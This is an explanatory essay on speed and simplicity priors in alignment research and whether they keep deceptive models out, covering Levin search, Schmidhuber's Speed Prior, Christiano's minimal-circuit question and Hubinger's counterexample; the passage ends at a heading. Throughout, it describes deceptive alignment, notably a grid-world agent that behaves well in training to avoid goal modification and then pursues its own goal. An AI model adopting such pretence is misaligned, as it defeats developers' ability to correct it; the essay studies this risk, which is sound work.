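# Speed priors, memorisation, and whether mixing speed with simplicity keeps deceptive models out

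## Background: programs, priors and deceptive models

A speed prior is a rule for choosing among computer programs that favours those that finish quickly. Computer scientists first devised such rules for prediction and search. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend, later took them up out of worry about systems that behave well in training only because it helps some other goal later. This pretence takes extra computation, so a rule that penalises computation might count against it.

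### Why training data leave programs tied

Machine learning produces a program by adjusting the numerical weights of a neural network until its outputs score well on a set of training examples. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (Shavit, 2022) describes this as a search through a space of programs for one that does well on the task. But many programs do equally well. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, gave an example in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. Suppose developers train a model on small mazes with a green arrow at each exit, and reward it for reaching the exit. They might end up with a program that heads for exits or one that heads for green arrows. The two behave identically on every training maze, so the developers can't tell from the training scores which one they have. The difference shows only when the model is tried on a larger maze with the arrow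 somewhere in the middle.

Something other than the data has to break the tie. Machine-learning researchers call this inductive bias, which *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines as roughly anything besides the observed data that makes a learning process prefer one solution to another. The mathematical counterpart is a prior, which uses probabilities or penalties to express a preference among programs that fit the training data equally well. A penalty of c bits corresponds to a probability proportional to 2^(−c), so a program with a penalty ten bits larger than another's is about a thousand times less likely.

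Training a real network favours some rules, sometimes strongly, over others that fit the data equally well. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) describes a network that learns to separate blue shapes of one form from red shapes of another. When the colours are swapped, the network could sort the shapes by colour or by form, and it consistently sorts them by colour.

### Description length and running time

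The argument about deception depends on a program's length and its running time, and a small function illustrates both. The function decides whether a string of sixteen zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The training data hold 1,000 strings with their answers. One program that fits the data uses a rule. It starts with the answer "even", reads the string digit by digit, and flips the answer each time it reads a 1. Another program is a lookup table, which stores the 1,000 answers and computes nothing for other inputs.

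| | Short rule | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | a few hundred bits | about 17,000 bits (16 for each string, 1 for its answer) |
| Running time | 16 steps, one per digit | 1 step, a jump to the stored entry |
| The other 64,536 strings | correct answer | no answer |

A program's description length is the number of bits needed to write it down. Its running time is the number of steps it takes on an input, either averaged over inputs or in the worst case. A simplicity prior favours programs with short descriptions, so it favours the rule over the lookup table. A pure speed prior penalises only running time, and its basic problem is that it favours the lookup table.

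In its simplest form, a mixed prior penalises a program by its description length plus λ times its running time, where λ is the number of bits added per step. If the rule takes 300 bits and 16 steps, and the lookup table takes 17,000 bits and one step, their penalties are 300 + 16λ and 17,000 + λ. The prior then favours the rule as long as λ is below about 1,100.

Description length is harder to define for a neural network than the example suggests. Hubinger means the length of the code if someone rewrote the network's algorithm in an ordinary programming language. That length depends on the language. Theorists often ignore this because translating between languages adds only a constant, but Carlsmith doubts that the constant is always harmless and prefers to count the parameters (the adjustable weights) that a network uses to encode the algorithm.

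There is some evidence that neural networks favour simplicity in a measurable sense. *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) summarises experiments in which Vallé-Perez and colleagues gave untrained networks random weights and found that they mostly computed simple functions of zeros and ones. Real-world data also tend to have simple descriptions, which would help explain why such networks do well on unseen inputs. It is much less clear whether the same preference extends to a model's goals. Carlsmith points out that a simpler theory of the world is more likely to be true, but that goals aren't true or false in the same way.

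### Learned search and deceptive models

Some of the programs that training might produce do their own search when they run. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. A trained model that does this performs learned search, which the paper calls mesa-optimization. The definition depends on how a system works internally, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because the search for a working design was done by the person who designed it.

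Some tasks need learned search more than others. A few fixed rules are enough for perfect tic-tac-toe, whereas the best chess programs of 2019 searched through possible moves. The difference depends partly on program length and running time. To get through one long maze, a program can store every turn, which takes many bits, or store a general method for finding paths, which takes fewer bits but more steps. A simplicity prior might pick the general method even if the training data contained only one maze. Hubinger and colleagues expected a time penalty to favour rules of thumb worked out during training instead.

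The variety of the environment also matters, and they gave a toy model of its effect. Suppose an environment has N situations, each needing its own policy. Training can apply P bits of optimisation, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies, and must use f(x) of them to build a model that supplies x bits of its own each time it runs. Every situation then gets (P − f(x))/N + x bits. As N grows, training's contribution to each situation shrinks while the model still supplies x bits, so varied environments favour learned search.

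A model that searches has an objective, but developers score only its behaviour, so its objective can differ from the training objective. In another maze example from the same paper, all the doors in training are red, and a model rewarded for reaching doors may learn to pursue red things instead. It will fail when the doors are blue, but it isn't deceptive. In the debate about speed priors, a model counts as honest if it directly pursues a goal that fits the training objective, as this one does, even if it generalises badly.

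A deceptive model has a goal of its own and performs well in training because doing so helps it achieve that goal later. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent on a grid of nine squares. The developers want the agent to go to corner A, but its own goal is corner B. It will run five times, and the first two runs are training. If it goes to B in either training run, the developers replace its goal with theirs. An agent that goes to B straight away therefore gets there only once, while one that goes to A in both training runs keeps its goal and can go to B in the remaining three.

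According to the paper, the example works only if the model has a goal that extends past the next update to its weights, understands that training selects for some objective, has an idea what that objective is, and expects the threat of modification to end. Much bad behaviour doesn't meet these conditions. A language model that copies a common programming bug when it could write the correct code is dishonest in a sense, as Hubinger's 2022 talk allows, but it doesn't do so for any later purpose. Carlsmith calls the models at issue "schemers", a term he reserves for models that play along with training to gain power for themselves or other AIs.

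### Why simplicity might favour deception and speed might count against it

The fullest informal argument that a simplicity prior can favour deceptive models comes from Hubinger's talk. It assumes that a model consists of a picture of the world, a search procedure and a goal. On a demanding task, every successful model needs roughly the same picture and procedure, so any difference in description length has to come from the goal. An honest model has to encode the full training goal, which takes many bits if the developers want something complicated. A deceptive model can have any goal that extends far enough into the future, so the prior can favour the shortest such goal, for instance having as many gold coins as possible for ever.

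At run time, the deceptive model works out from its short goal and its knowledge of the world that it should find out what the trainers want and do that for now. It repeats this reasoning in each run, so its weights don't need to store the conclusion separately. A more complicated training goal makes the honest model's description longer, while the deceptive model's stays about the same length.

An honest model could use the same trick. Its goal might be a pointer, such as "whatever these people want", with the details worked out at run time. Hubinger replies that the pointer has to be right in every training situation, which also takes bits. He compares it to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees. That rule is a short way to specify "mother", but it gives the wrong answer if humans raised the duckling.

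Carlsmith thinks a deceptive model would probably be only slightly simpler than an honest one. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters devotes one per cent of them to 10,000 concepts as complicated as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters, a millionth of the whole. Even that overstates the saving, because a deceptive model also needs the concept of honesty in order to imitate it. The saving is therefore only the difference between pointing a goal at one concept and pointing it at another, when the model already has both. Carlsmith also notes that the reasoning deception requires may take extra parameters. These are serious reasons to doubt that the effect is large. Hubinger leaves its size open, saying that the gap between deceptive and honest models could be ten bits or ten thousand.

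A related argument relies on counting goals rather than measuring them. In *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?*, Xu (2020) argues that very many goals would give a model reason to do what training rewards, while very few match the training objective, so a model picked at random from those that do well would probably be deceptive. But training does not pick models at random. Carlsmith observes that even if deceptive goals outnumbered honest ones by 2^100 to one, a hundred training steps that each halved the possibilities would be enough to overcome the odds, provided that something made those steps worth taking.

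Penalising running time could help keep deceptive models out. The honest model works directly from its goal to the task, while the deceptive model must first reason from its goal of gold coins to doing what the trainers want, every time it runs. Hubinger and colleagues expected it to spend further steps looking for a good moment to stop pretending. They could not say how much time this adds, and thought it might be small compared with the time needed to solve a hard task. They also noted that working directly from the developers' full goal can be slow, and that a crude substitute, such as seeking red things, is quicker. A time penalty that keeps deceptive models out may therefore let in honest models with the wrong goal.

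### Two routes to deception

The argument so far compares finished programs, and training finds a deceptive one because the prior favours it. Shavit calls this "malign priors" and distinguishes it from "path dependence", in which a goal acquired early in training persists. The model picks up a rough goal, such as green arrows, before it understands much. Later it grasps that it is in training and what its trainers reward, and it then behaves well to protect the goal it has. Because of this behaviour, training no longer pushes that goal to change.

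Xu thinks this is likely because, once a rough goal agrees with the intended one in 99 per cent of cases, training does little to bring it closer, while the model keeps learning about its situation. Wheaton argues the opposite in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, saying that a model will probably understand the training goal before it pursues any goals.

Which route deserves more attention depends on how much the order of events in training affects the outcome. The evidence Hubinger collects is mixed. Copies of the language model BERT, after further training on identical data, sometimes handled new tasks quite differently, which suggests that the path matters. Mingard and colleagues, however, compared gradient descent, the usual training method, with drawing weights at random and keeping only the draws that perform well. Both methods reached particular solutions with similar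 probability, which suggests that the path hardly matters. Hubinger leaned slightly towards the view that it hardly matters. Carlsmith guesses that the path does matter, and that a deceptive model would most likely come from an early goal that training locks in, since he thinks a direct comparison of finished models would favour non-deceptive ones.

If he is right, even the best possible prior would leave a good part of the danger in place. The debate about speed priors is still mostly about malign priors, because a speed prior ranks finished programs. Shavit hoped that closing this route would reduce the problem to getting a model's goals right early in training, before it has learned enough to deceive anyone.

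Any prior proposed for this purpose must meet two requirements. It must avoid memorisation, so that the program it selects still works on inputs outside the training data. It must also avoid deception, by favouring some honest model over every deceptive model that fits the data equally well. A simplicity prior does well on memorisation but may fail on deception, while a pure speed prior clearly fails on memorisation. The case for a mixed prior depends on whether some weighting of speed against simplicity meets both requirements and continues to do so as tasks get harder.

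## 1973 to 2016: The first speed priors already counted program length

The first formal speed priors combined speed with simplicity. They came from a method for searching all possible programs, in which the total work depends on both the length and the running time of the program being sought.

### Levin's universal search

In 1973 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin published a two-page note, *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, on problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as finding a mathematical proof of limited length. Most of the note concerns six problems that are as hard as any other of this kind. Its final theorem is that every problem of this kind has an algorithm that takes the least possible time, up to a constant factor and an added term polynomial in the length of the problem.

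Levin did not describe the algorithm. Trakhtenbrot (1984), in *A Survey of Russian Approaches to Perebor (Brute-Force Search) Algorithms*, suspects that this is one reason why the theorem got so little attention, and recalls that his own colleagues in Novosibirsk never knew of the method. The idea appears in Levin's work of 1980. The search checks candidate solutions in order of a cost, now called Kt:

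Kt = program length + log₂(running time)

The program is whichever one produces the candidate most cheaply, and the time includes checking the candidate.

The logarithm comes from the way the search divides its time. In the usual version, it runs all programs in parallel and gives a program of l bits a fraction 2^(−l) of the steps. If a 20-bit program needs 1,000 steps to solve the problem, the search finds the solution after about 2^20 × 1,000 steps, or about a billion. In general, if the program needs t steps, the search takes 2^l × t steps, and the base-2 logarithm of that is l + log₂ t. Adding one bit to the program's length therefore doubles the search time, as does doubling its running time.

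The factor 2^l doesn't grow with the size of the problem, so Levin could treat it as a constant. But the constant is very large, about 10^30 for a 100-bit program.

### Schmidhuber's Speed Prior

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a general simplicity prior for predicting sequences. Suppose a computer receives random coin flips as its program. Solomonoff's prior M gives a string x the probability that the computer's output starts with x. A particular program of l bits comes up with probability 2^(−l), however long it takes to run. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, objected that M therefore gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. M also cannot be computed exactly, because no computable rule determines when to stop waiting for slow programs.

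Schmidhuber had already worked out an alternative two years earlier, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*. He wanted a prior over possible histories of the universe, and imagined a "Great Programmer" who computes all of them with limited resources. This programmer would use the most efficient method available and would be less likely to run computations that needed more resources. Schmidhuber concluded that everything this method cannot compute within t steps should have a total probability inversely proportional to t. Under this prior, the universe has a probability of at most 2^(−n) of lasting 2^n times as long as it has so far, unless its early states were unusually hard to compute.

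The efficient method is FAST, a modification of Levin's search. In phase i, it runs every program of at most i bits, giving a program of l bits 2^(i−l) steps. In phase 10, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. Phase 11 doubles these allowances and adds the 11-bit programs. So a program of l bits that needs t steps first finishes in phase l + log₂ t, rounded up, which is Levin's cost.

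Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the previous one, so Schmidhuber halved the weight from each phase to the next. The Speed Prior S is then

S(x) = Σᵢ 2^(−i) × Σₚ 2^(−l(p))

where the inner sum covers the programs p whose output starts with x by the end of their run in phase i.

An equivalent procedure, GUESS, makes the effect easier to see. It tosses a coin until it lands heads, and if that takes i tosses, it sets a time limit of 2^i steps. It then runs the computer, tossing the coin again for each program bit the computer requests and halving the time limit each time. A program that needs twice the running time is half as likely. But each program bit lowers the probability in two ways, because the coin has to land the right way and the halved time limit still has to be long enough.

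In earlier experiments, Schmidhuber had used a search much like GUESS, with a small set of training examples, to find programs that generate a neural network's weights. On several toy problems, the resulting networks did extremely well on a much larger set of unseen examples, and he reports that traditional training methods could not match them. These results suggest that such a search can help avoid memorisation, but it only reaches solutions that have very short programs.

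### How little the time penalty weighs

*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) rewrites S to show that it counts program length twice. Up to a constant factor, each program contributes 2^(−2l)/t, a penalty of 2l + log₂ t bits. The paper also defines a variant, S_Kt, in which each program contributes 2^(−l)/t, so the penalty is exactly Levin's l + log₂ t. The table compares these penalties with the linear penalty λt.

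| Prior | Penalty in bits | Cost of one more program bit | Cost of doubling the time from t to 2t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's M | l | 1 bit | nothing |
| S_Kt | l + log₂ t | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Schmidhuber's S | 2l + log₂ t | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Linear mixed prior | l + λt | 1 bit | λt bits |
| Linear pure speed prior | λt | nothing | λt bits |

A logarithmic penalty adds only 40 bits for a program that runs for a trillion steps. In the earlier example of strings with an odd number of ones, the short rule's 16 steps add four bits. The rule would have to run for about 2^16,700 steps before S_Kt ranked the lookup table above it.

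The penalty for each additional step also falls as a program takes more steps. Going from 16 steps to 17 adds about 0.09 bits, but one more step after a million adds about a millionth of a bit, so the penalty for a fixed amount of deceptive reasoning would shrink as tasks get longer.

Schmidhuber presented S as the opposite extreme from priors based on description size, which is hard to reconcile with a formula that counts length twice. Speed does outweigh length as n, the number of bits printed, grows, and Filan and colleagues proved that this holds for S_Kt as well as S. If one program prints the first n bits of a sequence in f(n) steps, then programs that take g(n) steps, where g grows faster than f, contribute a share of the probability that goes to zero as n goes to infinity. This is because the length of a program is fixed, while the gap in running time keeps growing.

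But this can take an extremely long time. Suppose one program needs n steps and another needs n² steps but is 100 bits shorter. The slower program's extra penalty is log₂ n bits, so S_Kt favours the faster one only when n is above 2^100. Under S, the threshold is 2^200. In this example, the shorter program wins on any sequence someone could observe, and both priors behave much more like simplicity priors than their name suggests.

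### Prediction without memorisation

These priors do well on the first requirement, avoiding memorisation, at least for the sequences Filan and colleagues studied. They considered a predictor that sees a sequence one bit at a time, guesses the next bit and incurs a loss between 0 and 1. They compared its expected loss with that of an ideal predictor that knows the process generating the sequence.

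For S_Kt, the result applies to any process whose probabilities a program can estimate, to within a constant factor, in polynomial time. Over n bits, the predictor's expected loss exceeds the ideal predictor's by at most

2D + 2√(LD)

where L is the ideal predictor's expected loss and D grows no faster than log n. Since L is at most n, the excess is at most of order √(n log n), so the average excess per bit goes to zero. If the sequence is fully determined and correct guesses incur no loss, L is zero and the predictor makes only about log n mistakes, up to a constant factor.

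The second bound works because the penalty depends on the logarithm of running time. The correct program has a fixed length, and if its running time is polynomial in n, its time penalty grows only like log n. The number of mistakes is at most a multiple of the total penalty. A program that stores the n bits has a penalty of at least n, which soon exceeds the correct program's. The constants depend on the sequence, and a long correct program can still allow many early mistakes.

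Schmidhuber's S has the same guarantee for determined sequences, but whether it holds for random ones is an open question. A program that reproduces n coin flips has to contain roughly n bits, and S counts each of them twice. This leaves a term in the bound that can grow as fast as n, which would make the bound useless. Filan and colleagues suspect that the guarantee fails for random sequences, but they have not proved it.

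None of these theorems addresses deception. They limit how many mistakes a predictor makes but not when it makes them, so a program that is right for a very long time and then wrong once, at the worst possible moment, would still satisfy every bound.

### What the priors cost to compute

The extra weight on length makes S easier to compute than S_Kt. After k phases of FAST, the unfinished programs together contribute at most 2^(−k) to S, but may contribute up to 2/(k+1) to S_Kt. Filan and colleagues showed that closely approximating S takes at most exponential time in the length of the string, while closely approximating S_Kt takes at most doubly exponential time. For sequences that some program can print in polynomial time, these bounds drop to polynomial time for S and exponential time for S_Kt.

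No algorithm can approximate either prior in polynomial time on all strings. If one could, a simple program could use it to print, at each position, whichever bit was less likely under the prior. That sequence would be computable in polynomial time, so the predictor should make only about log n mistakes on its first n bits, but it would get every bit wrong. So nobody could run these priors directly as a training method for large models, though they are useful for proving what a preference for short, fast programs can achieve.

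### Why time alone gives no probability

Dropping the length term creates a more basic problem. Suppose a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, halts after one step. There are infinitely many ways to add instructions that it never reaches, and every resulting machine is equally fast. A prior based only on running time must give all these machines the same weight, so their total weight is infinite unless each weight is zero. Schmidhuber made the same point against the physicist Max Tegmark's suggestion that all mathematical structures should have equal weight.

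Length solves the problem because there are only finitely many programs of each length, and longer ones can get smaller weights. The December 2022 review *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* notes that neither average nor maximum running time gives a proper distribution over Turing machines without a length term. It recommends using circuit size instead. There are only finitely many circuits of each size for a given number of inputs, because even useless gates count towards size, whereas unreachable instructions add nothing to running time.

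The machines that Filan and colleagues used are an exception because they have to read their whole program. A program of l bits therefore takes at least l steps, and only finitely many programs finish within any time limit. On these machines, a linear penalty of more than one bit per step would give a finite total without a separate length term, because the time spent reading the program already penalises length. A logarithmic penalty still would not, since as many as 2^l programs could finish in about l steps, each with a weight of about 1/l.

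The problem is less serious in practice. Developers can rank programs by running time without turning the ranking into probabilities, although many programs will tie. A neural network of fixed size, with weights stored to finite precision, also has only finitely many possible settings, so any finite penalty gives a proper probability distribution over them.

### Two meanings of "speed prior"

Alignment researchers later used the term much more broadly. Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior* (March 2022) uses "the speed prior" for a class of priors that combine circuit size with circuit depth, or running time with description length. The December review introduces the speed prior as a possible technique against deceptive alignment and uses the term for penalties on running time, circuit size or circuit depth.

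One commenter on *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* found this confusing, because the Speed Prior was a specific proposal from 2000, long before alignment was a field. The commenter pointed out that the review described why alignment researchers cared about it rather than what it was. They suggested a new term, or at least "a speed prior" and "speed priors", and a reply accepted that "a speed prior" was probably better. A commenter on Hubinger's post similarly complained that circuit size was a strange thing to call a speed prior, especially in contrast to simplicity.

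The objection is right, and it affects which results apply. Some alignment researchers, including Abram Demski, kept the logarithmic penalty on running time, but others made it linear or didn't penalise program length. A pure time penalty selects lookup tables, but Schmidhuber's prior doesn't. The bounds that Filan and colleagues proved also don't carry over to a linear penalty, because the correct program's penalty then grows in proportion to its running time and can exceed the penalty for storing the answers.

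## 2018 and 2019: The conjecture that the fastest solution is never deceptive

In May 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a hostile agent, and suspected that it couldn't. If he was right, a strong enough preference for efficiency would rule out deceptive models, at least in theory. In September 2019 Hubinger argued that the smallest circuit can be hostile, but his argument needs two assumptions that he showed to be plausible but didn't prove.

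### Christiano's question

*Open question* (Christiano, 2018) imagines someone who searches for an algorithm that predicted well in the past and then uses it to predict the future. The search may find a deceptive model, which Christiano calls a daemon. This is an agent with its own aims that predicts well because, for example, it has realised that only good predictors survive. When conditions change, it may start giving whatever answers serve its aims. Christiano didn't know whether daemons would be a problem in practice, but he wanted a strong argument that alignment would work, so the uncertainty was enough to worry him.

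He was fairly convinced that Solomonoff's simplicity prior has this problem, and blamed "too much compute", since that prior doesn't penalise running time. Selecting only for efficiency might remove the problem.

Christiano measured efficiency by the size of a Boolean circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates with no loops. Deciding whether a string of 16 binary digits has an odd number of ones takes 60 gates. Given 1,000 stored examples, a circuit that separately recognises each of the 500 or so strings with an odd number of ones takes about 8,000 gates when built in the obvious way. Every stored entry needs its own gates, so circuit size penalises memorisation in a way that running time doesn't.

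His reason for optimism is that a daemon would contain gates it doesn't need for the task. Suppose it uses 1,000 gates to decide whether to perform well and a million to do the task. During training the decision is always "yes", so someone could replace the 1,000 gates with a constant "yes". The new circuit would solve the problem equally well and could never decide to stop performing well. It would also be smaller, so the daemon wasn't the smallest circuit. Saving even one gate would be enough, so the conjecture doesn't depend on how much extra computation deception takes, though that amount matters a great deal for a mixed prior.

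Christiano also explained the intuition another way. Part of the daemon's computation solves the problem, so that part must exist inside the daemon as a smaller circuit. Taking the smallest circuit amounts to considering every possible way of extracting that part.

Turning this into a proof is hard because the two parts of the daemon may be entangled. In the extreme case, the circuit could be cryptographically obfuscated so that nobody could efficiently work out how it functions. The natural proof would be a recipe that turns any daemon into a smaller circuit for the same problem, but no efficient recipe can do that for an obfuscated one. This is more an obstacle to a proof than evidence against the conjecture, because obfuscation normally adds gates, which makes an obfuscated daemon unlikely to be the smallest circuit. A proof could still show that a smaller circuit exists without giving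 an efficient way to find it, but Christiano didn't have such a proof. He thought the lack of a clear definition of "daemon" was an even more serious problem.

Christiano also thought the answer itself had little practical importance, because almost all realistic learning methods have a strong simplicity prior. His example was weight sharing, where a neural network uses the same weights in many places. A network that applies nine weights at 10,000 positions in an image stores only nine numbers, but the equivalent circuit needs separate gates for each position, so weight sharing shortens the description while leaving the circuit about the same size. He valued the question mainly because the intuition was unusually strong, and the concepts needed to settle it might help with more important problems.

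### Demski's argument about search

Two months later, Abram Demski tried to extend the optimism to a prior that penalises both program length and running time, which he thought was a harder case. *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?* (Demski, 2018) uses a logarithmic time penalty, like Levin's. Demski called his argument "very fake" but hoped it might inspire real mathematics.

The argument is based on comparing a program that searches for an answer with one that already contains it. Suppose the answer is 40 bits long. A brute-force search tries up to 2^40 candidates, which adds a time penalty of 40 bits, the same as the length penalty for storing the answer. Starting the search with a hint doesn't reduce the total penalty, because each bit of hint halves the number of candidates but adds one bit to the program.

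| Program | Bits of the answer stored | Candidates to try | Time penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answer | 40 | none | 0 bits | 40 bits |
| Search with a 15-bit hint | 15 | 2^25, about 34 million | 25 bits | 40 bits |
| Brute-force search | 0 | 2^40, about a trillion | 40 bits | 40 bits |

These totals leave out the code for the search and the time needed to test each candidate, both of which would make the searching program less probable. A daemon that finds the answer by intelligent search can therefore be at most as probable as the program that already contains the answer. Demski admitted that "at most equally likely" was a rather sad conclusion.

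It also needs the very strong assumption that an agent can be intelligent only through brute-force search or through built-in knowledge that shortens the search at the rate in the table. A commenter on Demski's post gave the counterexample of solving linear equations in which every unknown is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. With 100,000 unknowns, storing the solution takes 100,000 bits, and trying every combination incurs a time penalty of the same size. Gaussian elimination, the standard method of removing one unknown at a time, takes roughly 10^15 steps, a penalty of about 50 bits. Its code has a fixed length, perhaps a few thousand bits, however many unknowns there are, so its total penalty is far smaller than that of either storage or brute force.

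Gaussian elimination shows that a short general method can save far more time than its length would suggest, though it isn't dangerous itself. The commenter thought Demski's assumption was more plausible for NP-hard problems, for which no fast general method is known. But the commenter doubted that these problems were a good model of intelligence, because if they were, every intelligent agent would need an enormous description, and there would be no better way to build one than brute force.

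Demski suggested that people think efficiently because evolution has put a lot of compressed advice into their genes. Another commenter objected that the genome holds only about 4 billion bits, and that all the computation humanity has ever done, generously estimated at 10^36 steps, adds only about 120 bits under a logarithmic penalty. People have written far more text than those bits could account for. The reply was that the advice might be a short learning algorithm, which can produce a lot of apparently optimised output. That may well be right, but it doesn't support Demski's assumption, because such an algorithm would be another short method that saves an enormous amount of search.

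Another problem arises when a program has to answer many questions. Storing 40-bit answers to 100 unrelated questions takes 4,000 bits. A brute-force search for all 100 adds a time penalty of about 47 bits, plus the code for the search, so its total penalty is much lower. Demski had a similar doubt, and thought that training in a complex enough setting might produce a general reasoner rather than a large compressed policy (a rule that gives an action for each situation). The argument works best for a single answer, but developers want much more than that from a trained model.

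Demski thought his assumption was probably false. If intelligence takes forms other than search, and researchers don't know all of them, training may find agents that are smarter than the training process. He considered this both the worst case for daemons and the most likely one.

### Hubinger's construction

Hubinger's reply to Christiano came out of research he did at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) accepts that a deceptive model needs extra time, for instance to check whether training is over. Its argument depends on what happens when the most efficient way to do a task is to learn how to do it.

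The tasks are problems such as "classify this image according to these training data", where the training data are part of the input and differ from one problem to the next. A circuit might handle many such problems by running a learning algorithm on the data it receives and then applying the resulting policy. This is meta-learning, where training produces a model that itself learns.

Formally, each task T has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for the starting state and for moving between states, and a reward for each action. V_T(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect on task T. Hubinger takes a collection of N tasks and considers the smallest circuit whose average expected reward over the collection is at least some threshold B. He then makes two assumptions:

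1. This circuit works by searching for a good policy and then running it.
2. On at least one task in the collection, which he calls T_bad, the policy it finds is deceptive.

The next step is to combine the N tasks into one. The combined task begins by picking one of the originals at random, with equal probability, and drawing a starting state from it. From then on the states, actions and rewards are those of the chosen task, and there is no way to move into another. The expected reward on the combined task is therefore

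V*(π) = (1/N) × Σ_T V_T(π)

which is the same average as before. With the same threshold B, a circuit is good enough for the combined task exactly when it is good enough for the collection, so the smallest circuit is the same in both cases. Some of the starting states come from T_bad, and there the circuit finds and runs a deceptive policy. The combined task is thus a single task whose smallest solution behaves deceptively, contrary to Christiano's conjecture.

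The proof is mostly routine and never uses the meaning of "deceptive", so it would work equally well with "bad at chess" in its place. If the smallest circuit for a collection of tasks plays bad chess on one of them, the smallest circuit for the combined task does too. In the discussion below the post, Hubinger agreed that the proof could be made much more general, and said he had described the learning algorithm to make the two assumptions believable. The strength of the argument therefore depends on those assumptions.

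### Why the fastest search may find a slow program

The main idea behind the second assumption is that the fastest way to find a program that works need not find a program that runs fast. For example, Levin's search takes about 2^l × t steps to find a program that is l bits long and runs for t steps. Suppose two policies would solve a task, one with 20 bits and 1,000 steps, the other with 40 bits and 10 steps. The search takes about a billion steps to find the first and about 11 trillion to find the second. If the policy will run only once, stopping at the first takes far less computation overall, although that policy runs a hundred times slower. *Musings on the Speed Prior*, where Hubinger restated the argument in 2022, describes such policies as the most "reachable" ones, which are likely to be simple.

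This brings back the simplicity prior, because the search inside the circuit favours short policies, even though the outer selection penalises the size of the whole circuit. If short policies tend to be deceptive on demanding tasks, as Hubinger believes, the smallest circuit may well find a deceptive policy.

It also explains why Christiano's trick of going straight to "yes" might fail. The trick removes gates that only decide whether to perform well, and a circuit that learns may have no such gates. Its general-purpose machinery runs whatever policy the search finds, and must be large enough for the hardest tasks. On an easier task some of this machinery is spare, and a policy could use it to reason about deception without making the circuit larger.

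Hubinger points out that the circuit, in a sense, searches as well as it can for a policy that solves the problem, then runs it. But the easiest policy to find may be a bad one. An outer objective that made the inner search look only for minimal circuits might avoid this. Hubinger left the design of such an objective as an open problem, which researchers took up in 2022.

### How strong the two assumptions are

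The first assumption is fairly plausible when the collection of problems is large and varied. If there are only a few problems, the smallest circuit would probably store the answers, as Hubinger acknowledges. Each extra problem adds gates to a circuit that stores answers, while a learning algorithm stays the same size, so with enough problems the learning algorithm should be smaller. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that a fast program would simply contain the best policy. Hubinger answered that circuit size and running time penalise stored answers differently.

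The second assumption is much harder to judge. It is trivially true for some tasks, since a task that rewards deceiving an opponent will produce a policy that deceives. The argument is interesting only if deception appears on a task that doesn't call for it, and Hubinger gives no example of such a task. He relies on the general argument that simple policies for complex tasks tend to be deceptive. Carlsmith's later estimate makes that argument look weaker, and Hubinger himself notes that it doesn't carry over straightforwardly to real machine-learning systems.

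Hubinger also defines deceptive behaviour broadly, to include any model that generalises so badly that it causes a malign failure. This makes the second assumption easier to satisfy. A deceptive model in the stricter sense needs a goal that extends beyond training and a reason to expect that good performance now will help it later. A policy that a circuit learns from a hundred labelled images, uses once and then discards has little opportunity to develop either. A policy for a long and varied task could have both, but the dispute is about whether the most efficient learning algorithm would find such a policy.

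So the construction is not a counterexample, but it does show that Christiano's intuition does not cover cases where learning is the most efficient solution. It also shows that an efficiency penalty on the whole model does not guarantee anything about the policies the model itself finds. Hubinger thought a time penalty might still be part of a solution.

### Two ways the argument could fail

In December 2021 a researcher Hubinger was mentoring described two ways the argument could be wrong. One is that learning might never be the fastest way to solve a problem. People use machine learning because they don't know how to write the finished program, and if they had that program, running it would surely be faster than learning it from scratch each time.

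The researcher answered that a speed prior usually counts description length as well as time. A lookup table grows in proportion to the number of tasks, while a learning algorithm should grow much more slowly, so learning eventually has the lower penalty. A compressed table might also grow slowly, but one reply was that good compression is itself a kind of learning. Chess endgame tables can fill petabytes, and an ordinary compression program won't shrink them much, but a program of a few kilobytes can calculate the same results. A prior that weighs storage against time would probably select a mixture, with a few megabytes for the most common endgames and a short program that works out the rest when needed. The same method would serve for many board games, so training on many of them would favour a model that learns it.

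Another commenter pointed out that a hash table, which calculates where each entry is stored, finds an answer in roughly constant time however many entries there are. Someone conceded in reply that a lookup table always beats learning if a program can store a huge table and read only the part it needs. A circuit can't do this, because all its gates count whether or not a given input uses them. Hubinger's argument therefore applies to circuit size, and perhaps to mixed priors, but not to a pure speed prior, which favours the lookup table.

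The other possibility is that the time penalty also restrains the learning inside the model. If developers add running time to the training loss, gradient descent will adjust the inner learning algorithm too, and might push it towards faster policies. In the example of the two policies, the faster one saves 990 steps per use but takes about 11 trillion more steps to find, so the penalty would favour it only if the model used it more than about 11 billion times.

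## 2019 to March 2022: Why a penalty on running time alone selects lookup tables

Hubinger's construction assumes that learning is the most efficient way to handle a large collection of tasks. In the discussion of his 2019 post, Shah objected that without a preference for simplicity, a learning program has to compete with a giant lookup table, which can be very fast. Shah meant this as a reason to doubt that fast programs would contain deceptive policies, but it is also a serious problem for speed priors, because a lookup table is useless on inputs it doesn't contain.

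### Shah's lookup table and Hubinger's reply

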